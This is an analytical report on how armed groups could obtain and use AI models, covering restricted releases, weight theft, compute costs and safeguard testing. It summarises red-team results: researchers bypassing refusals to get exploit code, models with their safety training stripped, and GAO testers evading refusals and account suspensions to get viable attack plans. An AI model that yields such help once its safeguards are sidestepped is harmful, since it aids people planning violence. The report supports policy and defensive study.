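Developers don't sell everything they build. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use the model for disinformation. In 2026 the main concern is hacking. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model to only a handful of organisations, saying no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it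 released a public version with new safeguards.

Anthropic has kept the two-tier arrangement since then. When it upgraded both models in September, it released Fable 5.1 generally but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after a request from the US government.

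An armed group would fail any serious vetting. To use a restricted model, it would have to take over an approved partner's account or recruit someone who worked there, and each partner a developer approves adds more potential recruits. Restriction therefore makes access much harder, but how long it helps depends on the open-weight lag, because a group that can't get Mythos 5 can wait for an equally good model that it can download. RUSI's commentary criticises the debate for concentrating on closed models, and argues that the operator's skill and the software built around a model also matter a great deal.

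### The US order of June 2026

The US government can quickly shut off a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a government licence before it exported either model or gave any foreign national access to it. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but did not apply to Anthropic's other models.

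Anthropic suspended both models for everybody, though Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order took effect at once and, the company says, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, based on a copy of the letter, reported that officials' stated worry was about states. They feared the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. The researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code demonstrating how to exploit one.

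Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. If they were right, anyone could download the ability that the order was meant to contain.

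The government lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed restricted under Anthropic's own rules. In return, Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

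It is unclear whether the order was lawful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that companies had relied on three Commerce Department advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, to treat remote use of software as not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department explicit power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department doesn't already have it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The controls ended before the question was settled.

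A nationality rule would be a very crude way to stop armed groups. It would shut out hospitals and banks in allied countries, while an American sympathiser could go on using the model on a group's behalf. The episode does show that a government can make a hosted model unavailable within hours if it is willing to accept the disruption to everyone else, but it cannot do the same with a model that people have already downloaded.

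### Stealing the weights

The remaining way to get a model that its developer won't release is to steal it. A thief with a full copy of the weights could run the model for as long as the hardware lasted, without the developer's monitoring, account bans or classifiers.

The standard analysis is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 kinds of attack that could expose a model's weights, from ordinary hacking to bribing staff, and sorted attackers into five classes by ability. Well-resourced terrorist organisations are in the third class, along with major criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. Nevo and colleagues describe an operation at this level as roughly ten experienced security professionals working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. The two classes above it are state operations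 with far more people and money.

Al-Shabaab or JNIM could find $1 million but would find it much harder to recruit ten professional hackers, given that Islamic State and al-Qaeda are publicly appealing for people with cyber skills. An insider might be able to steal the weights with less help, but few people have access to them, and a company can watch those people closely. A thief would also have to move terabytes of data out of a guarded network without anyone noticing.

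Security incidents made public in 2026 show that AI companies are vulnerable, but nobody reported stolen weights. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that the company had seen no sign of access to model weights. The engineer later pleaded not guilty. That same month, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours through another company's software. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

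Breaking into a company's office systems is much easier than copying its best model, which the company should be keeping on separate, better-protected machines. Cathedral's use of agents is more worrying, because if AI can do part of an intrusion, an attacker may need fewer than ten professionals. Defenders have the same tools, and a company that owns the strongest model can use it to check its own security first.

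For most armed groups, theft would also be a poor investment. A group could spend several months and $1 million stealing a model, and by the time it had the copy working, one almost as good might be free to download. The group would still need powerful hardware to run the stolen model. Theft makes more sense for a state, or for criminals who want to sell the model, and an armed group might benefit if either of them leaked a copy. A similar leak happened in 2023, when Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers and somebody posted them publicly within about a week.

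### The four routes compared

| | Ordinary account | Resold or stolen access | Open-weight download | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | A subscription, or a few cents per answer | Unknown, probably below the official price | Free, plus hardware or rented machines | Perhaps $1 million, plus powerful hardware |
| **Skills and connection** | Basic computer skills and a working connection for every request | The same, plus a criminal contact | Some technical skill; one download, or a copy on a drive | Expert hackers or an insider, then skilled staff to run the model |
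| **Model obtained** | Current frontier model, with safeguards | The same, if the seller is honest | At best three to seven months behind; safeguards removable | Possibly better than any public model, without the company's monitoring |
| **Who can cut it off** | The company, or a government that orders it to | The company, the seller or the police | Nobody, unless the group rents its machines | Nobody, once the group has a working copy, unless it rents its machines |
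| **Trace left** | Account details, payment and requests | Requests under another name, and the seller's records | Possibly a download record; a customer record if the group rents machines | Evidence of the break-in; a customer record if the group rents machines |

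## How much computing power it takes to run a model, once or at scale

A group that downloads a model for free still needs a machine to run it on. Memory is the first limit on which machines it can use, because the machine's chips have to hold all of the model's parameters while the model runs.

### Fitting a model into memory

The calculation is simple:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bytes stored for each parameter

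Developers commonly train models with two bytes per parameter. Users can round each parameter to one byte or half a byte, which is called quantization and usually slightly reduces accuracy. A model with 120 billion parameters needs 240 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per parameter but only 60 GB at half a byte.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at half a byte each | Machine that can hold it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
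| Gemma 4 E4B (Google) | 4 billion | 2 GB | An ordinary laptop | Often nothing extra |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A desktop with one gaming card | Under $2,500 for the card |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 109 billion | 55 GB | A workstation, or one rented data-centre chip | $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to rent |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | About 24 rented chips | $36 to $72 an hour to rent |

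The rental prices come from Denain and Wu and are for a common Nvidia chip with 80 GB of memory. The gaming card's price dates from August 2025 and may have risen since, as memory has become scarcer. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, described a shortage that was still getting worse in October.

A model also needs memory beyond what its parameters take up. As it reads, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recalculating them. This store grows with the length and number of conversations, so a machine that can barely hold the parameters will fail on a long document. The table therefore allows 24 chips for Kimi K3, although 18 could hold the parameters alone.

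Memory limits speed as well. To produce each token, the chip has to fetch parameters from memory, which sets a ceiling for a single conversation:

tokens per second ≤ gigabytes the chip can fetch per second ÷ gigabytes of parameters used per token

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can read about 1,000 GB a second from its memory, which limits Qwen 3.6 27B to about 74 tokens a second. A hobbyist ranking by Intelligibberish (2026) puts the actual speed at 30 to 40, still faster than most people read. Some models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. One sparse version of Qwen 3.6 has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, and it runs at 100 to 120 tokens a second on the same card. It still needs enough memory for all 35 billion, so sparse design makes big models faster but doesn't help them fit on a home computer.

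Data centres face the same constraint. Li (2026) argues in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that chips should be judged by their memory and the connections between them as well as by FLOP per second. So the FLOP available to a group are a poor guide to which models it can run.

### How soon frontier performance reaches a home computer

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

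The real lag is probably longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. In Epoch's data, Microsoft's small Phi-4 model, from December 2024, was six months behind on the science exam, where it beat the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024. But on LMArena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, Phi-4 rated slightly below the GPT-4 of June 2023, which put it at least eighteen months behind.

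A more recent forecast, *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), is less optimistic about small machines. It predicted that a model running on one RTX 5090 gaming card would match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. The best open-weight models already trail closed ones by about four months, so a model on a gaming card would be nearly two years behind the frontier. This is one speaker's prediction, but a lag of one to two years seems a reasonable working estimate for a group with one good computer.

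Such a group would still have a useful assistant that works without the internet. According to Intelligibberish, Qwen 3.6 27B scores 77% on a test of fixing real software bugs.

### The price of an answer

A group that buys answers from a company doesn't need its own hardware to run a model, and the price of an answer of fixed quality is falling much faster than the price of chips. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

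The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The 13-fold average is near the bottom of the tenfold-to-thousandfold range in older estimates, and Epoch AI had warned that the fastest drops in that range might not last.

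One reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the 13-fold fall comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. Buyers benefit from a subsidised price as much as from an efficient one while it lasts, but the price could rise again. Another reader, Mira, objected that finishing real work also involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and expected the cost of these to fall much more slowly. This seems right, and it matters more to an armed group than to most customers, because a mistake in an operation can get people killed or expose the group.

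Using the newest models at full strength is also getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmark tests has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score has fallen. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this expense will persist, because harder problems need more computation and every user has to pay for it again. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) recounts Epoch's reply, which accepted the logic but disputed the assumption that the price of computation for a given result would stay constant. Ord and Epoch can both be right, because a group's costs fall if it only wants last year's capabilities but rise if it always wants the latest.

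### Buying better results with more computation

A user can apply more computation to a single problem by having the model reason for longer before it answers, take more steps as an agent, or start again after a failure.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues at AISI (2026) gave AI agents simulated networks to break into and varied the number of tokens each attempt could use. One of the networks was the 32-step company network later used to test Kimi K3. In the March 2026 version of the study, raising the limit per attempt from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains hadn't levelled off. The person running the agent needed no extra skill to get these gains.

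The relationship was roughly logarithmic:

steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* are constants for each model, and *b* is the number of steps added by a tenfold increase in tokens. Spending more therefore keeps adding steps, but each one costs more than the last. Going from 100 million tokens to a billion adds about as many steps as going from 10 million to 100 million, but costs ten times as much.

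Newer models made a bigger difference than larger token budgets. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A group with little money would have gained far more by waiting 18 months for a better model than by increasing its token budget tenfold.

These networks were easier than many real ones because no defenders were there to notice an agent's mistakes and remove it. The same researchers' second network, which imitated an industrial control system, was much harder for the models. The best attempt in the March version completed three of its seven steps.

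A 100-million-token attempt is affordable for almost any organised group. Suppose 98 million of the tokens are input, mostly text the model has already read, and 2 million are output. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the attempt would cost about $860. If the company charged a tenth of the normal price for rereading stored text, a common discount, the cost would fall to around $160.

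Repeated attempts can also make up for an unreliable model. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If Kimi K3's one success in ten on the company network reflects a true success rate of 10%, ten more attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 would give a 90% chance. Ten attempts allow only a very rough estimate of that rate, and real attempts aren't independent, because a failed intrusion can alert the defender. Repeated attempts also don't help with a step that the model can't do.

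Epoch AI reports a measured cost for one difficult task, turning security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users have received the updates. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. If that cost falls 13-fold in a year, it will be about $77, or about $210 at the slower 4.7-fold rate. An armed group can pay any of these sums, but it would also need someone able to set up the work and use the result.

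### One adviser

The cheapest serious use of AI is as an adviser to one person. Suppose a member of a group asks 30 questions a day, each with 3,000 tokens of background, and the model produces 4,000 tokens in response, including its reasoning. At Fable 5.2's prices:

- input: 30 × 3,000 = 90,000 tokens a day, or $0.72
- output: 30 × 4,000 = 120,000 tokens a day, or $4.80

The total is about $5.50 a day, or $2,000 a year. Many customers could use a cheaper model. In July 2026, Dawan Africa (2026) reported figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showing that Claude Fable 5 cost close to $3 per task, while models from Meta and xAI with nearly the same scores cost 25 to 30 cents.

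Qwen 3.6 27B could produce the same 120,000 tokens in about an hour on a gaming card. The card would be idle for the other 23 hours of the day, so several members could share it.

Running a very large model privately costs far more. Renting 24 chips to run Kimi K3 would cost about $860 to $1,730 a day, at least 150 times as much as the Fable 5.2 account. Most of the waste comes from having only one user. Each time the chips fetch the parameters, they can produce a token for many conversations at once, so a company with thousands of customers spreads its hardware costs over all of them. A group could cut its daily bill to between $36 and $72 by renting the chips for an hour a day, but it would still pay a large premium to keep its questions from the model's developer.

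### A thousand agents

AI agents use far more computation than people asking questions. A study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reported by Quartz (2026), found that agents doing programming tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and code reasoning. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion, according to Downing. Much of the agents' total was text they had already processed, which takes less computation to process again but uses a lot of memory.

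Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that selling a fifth of that capacity at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Running one agent would therefore cost a buyer about $45 an hour using the low figures from both ranges, or about $18 using the high figures.

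That estimate is crude, but a separate calculation gives a similar answer. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that a leading agent produces 100 tokens a second, or 360,000 an hour. At Fable 5.2's prices, the output alone would cost $14.40 an hour.

A thousand agents running continuously for a year would work 8.76 million hours. With a frontier model, this would cost roughly $160 million to $390 million, which is more than Al-Shabaab's whole income. That amount is at most about 1% of what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its third-quarter rate.

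Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model. That is between 11 and 58 times as many as with frontier models. If the price per chip stayed the same, each agent would cost about $0.80 to $1.60 an hour, and a thousand of them would cost $7 million to $14 million a year. A rich insurgency or cartel could pay that, but it would be a major investment.

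An even smaller model could run on gaming graphics cards. At the speeds Intelligibberish lists, one card could run the sparse version of Qwen 3.6 fast enough for 01.me's standard agent. A thousand such cards would cost up to $2.5 million at 2025 prices and draw roughly half a megawatt. Running several agents on each card would reduce the number of cards needed, but the group would still need reliable power, cooling, and a building safe from bombing and raids.

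| Use | How the group runs it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, 30 questions a day | Account with a frontier model | $2,000 a year |
| One adviser, 30 questions a day | Small model on one gaming card | Under $2,500 once, plus the computer and electricity |
| Ten agents, nonstop for a week | Efficient open-weight model | $1,300 to $2,700 |
| Ten agents, nonstop for a week | Frontier model | $30,000 to $76,000 |
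| A thousand agents, nonstop for a year | Efficient open-weight model | $7 million to $14 million |
| A thousand agents, nonstop for a year | Frontier model | $160 million to $390 million |

### What a small budget covers

A group with a few thousand dollars can pay for translation, research, planning advice, everyday programming and a short burst of agent work on one hard problem. Even the ADF could afford an AI adviser for every commander. Compute is almost no longer a barrier to these uses, and a further fall in prices would make little difference.

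Money matters much more for tasks that reward breadth or endurance, such as searching thousands of programs for unknown flaws or keeping up a campaign against a defender who also runs agents. States and large companies can afford the best model for every agent, and their lead is growing in absolute terms. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. Fraud falls in between because it can pay for itself. If an agent costs a dollar an hour and brings in two, a criminal group can add agents for as long as it finds victims and the company supplying the compute doesn't notice.

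A thousand agents would also be hard to supervise. At 100 tokens a second each, they would produce 360 million tokens an hour, far more than any armed group could read. A group could still use that many agents for work that software can check automatically, such as by testing whether a program runs. If a trusted member had to judge each result, the number of trusted members would limit the group long before compute did.

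## How well company safeguards stop requests for help with attacks

Almost any armed group can afford a chatbot account, so the main obstacle to getting a hosted model's help with an attack is the company's safeguards, which work in several layers.

### The layers, and what a download removes

The first safeguard is training a model to refuse some requests. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), ChatGPT has to distinguish people who talk about violence because they are frightened, following the news or writing fiction from someone who is moving towards a real threat. A novelist and a bomber may type the same question, so a stricter model also refuses more novelists.

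Filters, such as the classifiers in Anthropic's Fable 5, are separate software that checks what goes into a model and what comes out. A company can update them without retraining the model.

Companies monitor accounts over time because a series of questions can reveal a purpose that a single question doesn't. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, conversations in which a user plans to harm others go to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police.

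A group that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware avoids every company safeguard except the model's trained refusals, which people can remove. If the group uses a model on someone else's machines, the owner could still add filters and checks. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, argues that companies that run open-weight models for customers are well placed to investigate who is using versions with the refusals removed at scale. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet.

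### Bans and reports to police

A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 exposed weaknesses in both account bans and referrals to police. OpenAI had already banned the attacker's ChatGPT account for breaking its rules, but it hadn't told the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for doing so. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the attacker opened a second account and kept talking to the chatbot. The family of a wounded child sued OpenAI, and the company promised the Canadian government that it would get better at detecting people who evade its safeguards.

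OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown, so the number that involved terrorism or an organised group is unknown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It also gave no baseline, so it is impossible to tell whether 200 is a lot (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). OpenAI plans to start publishing regular safety reports in early 2027, which may help.

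At the same time, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will answer more cautiously when someone's recent chats contain warning signs. It will also be able to end chats in which a user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

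These measures work better against lone attackers than against armed groups. A group's technician may ask calm, technical questions and never mention a grievance. If the company bans that person, another member can sign up. A referral to police helps only where they can reach the user, which they can in most of Canada but not in the parts of the Sahel that JNIM controls. An intelligence agency might still learn something from the account's records if the company recognised that the user belonged to a group.

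### What models do when asked directly

Two organisations have tested what happens when a user just asks, with no attempt to defeat the safeguards.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* describes how the researchers created fake user profiles, including some of minors, and ran 18 scenarios covering school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings in the United States and Europe. The researchers included clues to the user's motives in the conversations, so a chatbot had a fair chance of detecting where the questions were leading.

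Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and Claude was the only one that consistently tried to talk users out of violence, doing so in 76% of its responses. In a refusal quoted in Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence*, the chatbot listed the user's earlier questions and explained why together they were alarming. So a chatbot can connect a series of questions, but most of those tested either didn't or helped anyway.

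Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes. Google and OpenAI said they had since moved to newer models, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers. The results are a year old, and some of what counted as help, such as a map of a school campus, is easy to find without AI. They are most informative about impulsive individuals with no training or colleagues.

Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark is more relevant to organised groups. It lists about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism. A pilot published in July 2026 tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Testers asked each question once, in English, and accepted the first answer.

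Accounts of the pilot's size differ. Hadley counts nearly 2,500 graded responses, while Tech Against Terrorism's press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), gives almost 2,500 prompts. The German broadcaster DW's article *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) gives "more than 2,300". The difference hardly matters, since any of these totals works out to between 85 and 93 answers per model.

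About a third of the answers (32% in DW's account) were usable, meaning they gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Tech Against Terrorism judged this by having software run equivalent searches, compiling what a competent person could find in a similar time, and grading how much the answers added. Models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they opened with a refusal or a warning but still supplied the content, so counting refusals by their opening words would make the models look safer than they are.

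The "third" is a share of answers, not of models, and it includes answers from two models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Those two models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If all the answers from those two were usable, about 27% of the other 25 models' answers were.

Hadley calls every figure a lower bound because the testers never asked a second time. That is right for a persistent user of the same models, but 27% is an average across models that varied widely, so it isn't a minimum for any particular one. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral did worst apart from the two stripped models. Each model gave only about 90 answers, so chance alone could move its score by nine or ten percentage points, and small differences in ranking mean little. An armed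 group also isn't limited to the average, because it can try several models and keep the most helpful.

The safeguards were also sensitive to wording. Models helped with the same technical request 17% of the time when it was worded one way and 42% of the time when it was worded another. Hadley takes this as a sign of a structural weakness, since the content was equally dangerous in both versions.

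The subject of a request affected refusals even more. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives or acquiring firearms. They helped with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and about planning with agents. Developers seem to have concentrated on the subjects that sound most dangerous. An insurgency that already has bomb-makers may care more about the other subjects, which include much of an armed organisation's daily work. Harmful requests on those subjects are also harder to block, because most people who ask about moving people or keeping messages private are harmless.

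On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives combined, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the searches found. Nine produced content that the testers judged accurate enough to act on, including content on making explosives. One such answer is a low threshold for a model answering about 90 questions, but a single good answer could do more harm on these subjects than on any others.

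Tech Against Terrorism followed up in October by testing more than 130 models with hundreds of requests. Some prompts began by stating plainly that the user was a terrorist who meant to cause mass harm. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). This doesn't show that models had got worse since July, because the two tests counted different things.

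This standard is demanding because a model fails if it gives even one answer. Suppose a test had 100 mass-casualty questions and a model had a 99% chance of refusing each one. Its chance of answering at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The standard is defensible because an attacker may need only one answer, but a model that fails could still refuse nearly everyone who asked.

The October results also show directly how much safety training contributes. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026) reports that Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after its safeguards were removed. A high score for an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence that its safeguards would stop a group willing to use a modified copy.

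### What happens when the user keeps trying

At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the harder case of a user who expects to be refused and works around it. GAO chose the four most used AI platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and, after talking to experts, two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran the test covertly in April 2026.

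Safeguards triggered on all four platforms, with responses that included refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. GAO's testers bypassed these safeguards with already common techniques, and each platform then produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the information in the plans was not new. However, the platforms assembled scattered material into a viable plan in hours, work that GAO says would otherwise take weeks or months.

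GAO judged the plans viable after its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. This is better evidence than a score based only on reading the answers. But it shows only that experts thought the plans could work, not that a novice could have carried them out.

According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO ran the test only once on each platform and didn't disclose which platform produced which plan. The testers succeeded on all four platforms, but they would have had a 6% chance of doing so even if their real chance of success on each had been only 50%. The result supports the conclusion that safeguards often fail against a determined and capable user, but it isn't enough to rank the companies or estimate how often such a user would fail.

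Even if half of all attempts failed, that would not be very reassuring, because a user who fails can try again. Repeated attempts give the company more to notice, so monitoring and bans matter more as a user becomes more persistent. But the testers in GAO's test overcame safeguards that included account suspensions.

Claude did best in the CCDH test and was among the safest in the benchmark, yet it was also one of the four platforms that produced a plan for GAO. The first two tests measured how a model responds to someone who asks plainly, and companies differ a lot on that. GAO measured what a practised user can get in half a day, and all four companies fell short. Better refusals will probably stop impulsive individuals more often than organised groups, which can give the job to one patient member.

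All four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The models have indeed changed. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 two months after the test, but the classifiers it publicised with that model target cyberattacks, not bombings. It is unknown whether the same testers would succeed today. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, heard the companies' assurances and still called misuse of the technology a growing risk to the country.

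### From a usable answer to an attack

The people asking the questions in all these tests were professionals who could write clear prompts and tell good answers from bad ones, and no one was pursuing them. A fighter with little schooling might get less from the same model. The benchmark's pilot also used only English, and a group that works in Hausa or Arabic could find the safeguards weaker, the answers worse, or both.

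Groups also have some advantages over the testers. DW reports that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, which works against online threats, found extremists on messaging apps swapping prompts and sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. One person's success can therefore spread quickly to others. Boko Haram members have told Cambridge researchers that they used all four platforms GAO tested.

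People who get help from a chatbot may not act on it, or may try and fail. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles with its model's help and failed, ABC News reported. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help with terrorism or mass violence, and these are linked to more than 70 deaths. The cases show that attackers use chatbots, but they don't establish how many of the attacks would have failed, or never happened, without one.

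Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI was unlikely to make attacks more successful, because success depends on many things besides information. He expects more attacks to involve AI, but not necessarily a rise in the total number of attacks. Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information, but argues that a chatbot is more like a "bomb-making coach" than a bomb-making manual. A coach can correct a misunderstanding or keep somebody going when they are about to give up.

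The existing tests provide little evidence about coaching. The benchmark's pilot allowed one question and one answer, and GAO's testers stopped once they had a plan. Coaching would help later, when a real person had bought the wrong part or lost their nerve. It would probably matter most to people acting alone, since a group has its own means of keeping members committed.

### Ordinary terrorism in the companies' risk frameworks

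Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for before releasing a model and what they will do if they find them. Heath (2026) argues in *Closing the Gap* that these frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect conventional terrorism. Their main categories are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, high-yield explosives, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Shootings and truck bombs fall outside these categories or at their edge, although they are far more common than biological attacks.

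Heath compared the frameworks of three companies with their system cards, the documents that report how a developer tested a particular model.

| Company and framework | Is terrorism a separate risk area? | Extremism in a recent system card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No, but it names terrorists as possible users of chemical, biological and similar weapons | GPT-5.5: a category of disallowed content |
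| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No | Mythos 5 and Fable 5: a scenario for testers |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | No | Gemini 3.5 Flash: no similar mention |

All three companies ban terrorist use in their usage policies. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in those system cards, so outsiders can't tell what the testers asked or what would have counted as a bad result.

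Governments have similar priorities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't include terrorism among its four systemic risks. Britain's AISI tests for criminal misuse without naming terrorism, and NIST's risk framework in the US doesn't mention it. A bill before Congress would require yearly assessments of terrorists' use of AI but place no duties on developers. When AISI helped to test OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, the work centred on biological misuse, though CyberScoop also mentions bomb-making instructions.

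Heath also sees a gap in testing, and found only two public tests devoted to terrorism that predate Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. Both were academic, and neither was repeated. One, from West Point in 2024, analysed 2,250 requests to five platforms, and the other, XGuard, used 3,840 prompts. Safeguards failed at meaningful rates in both.

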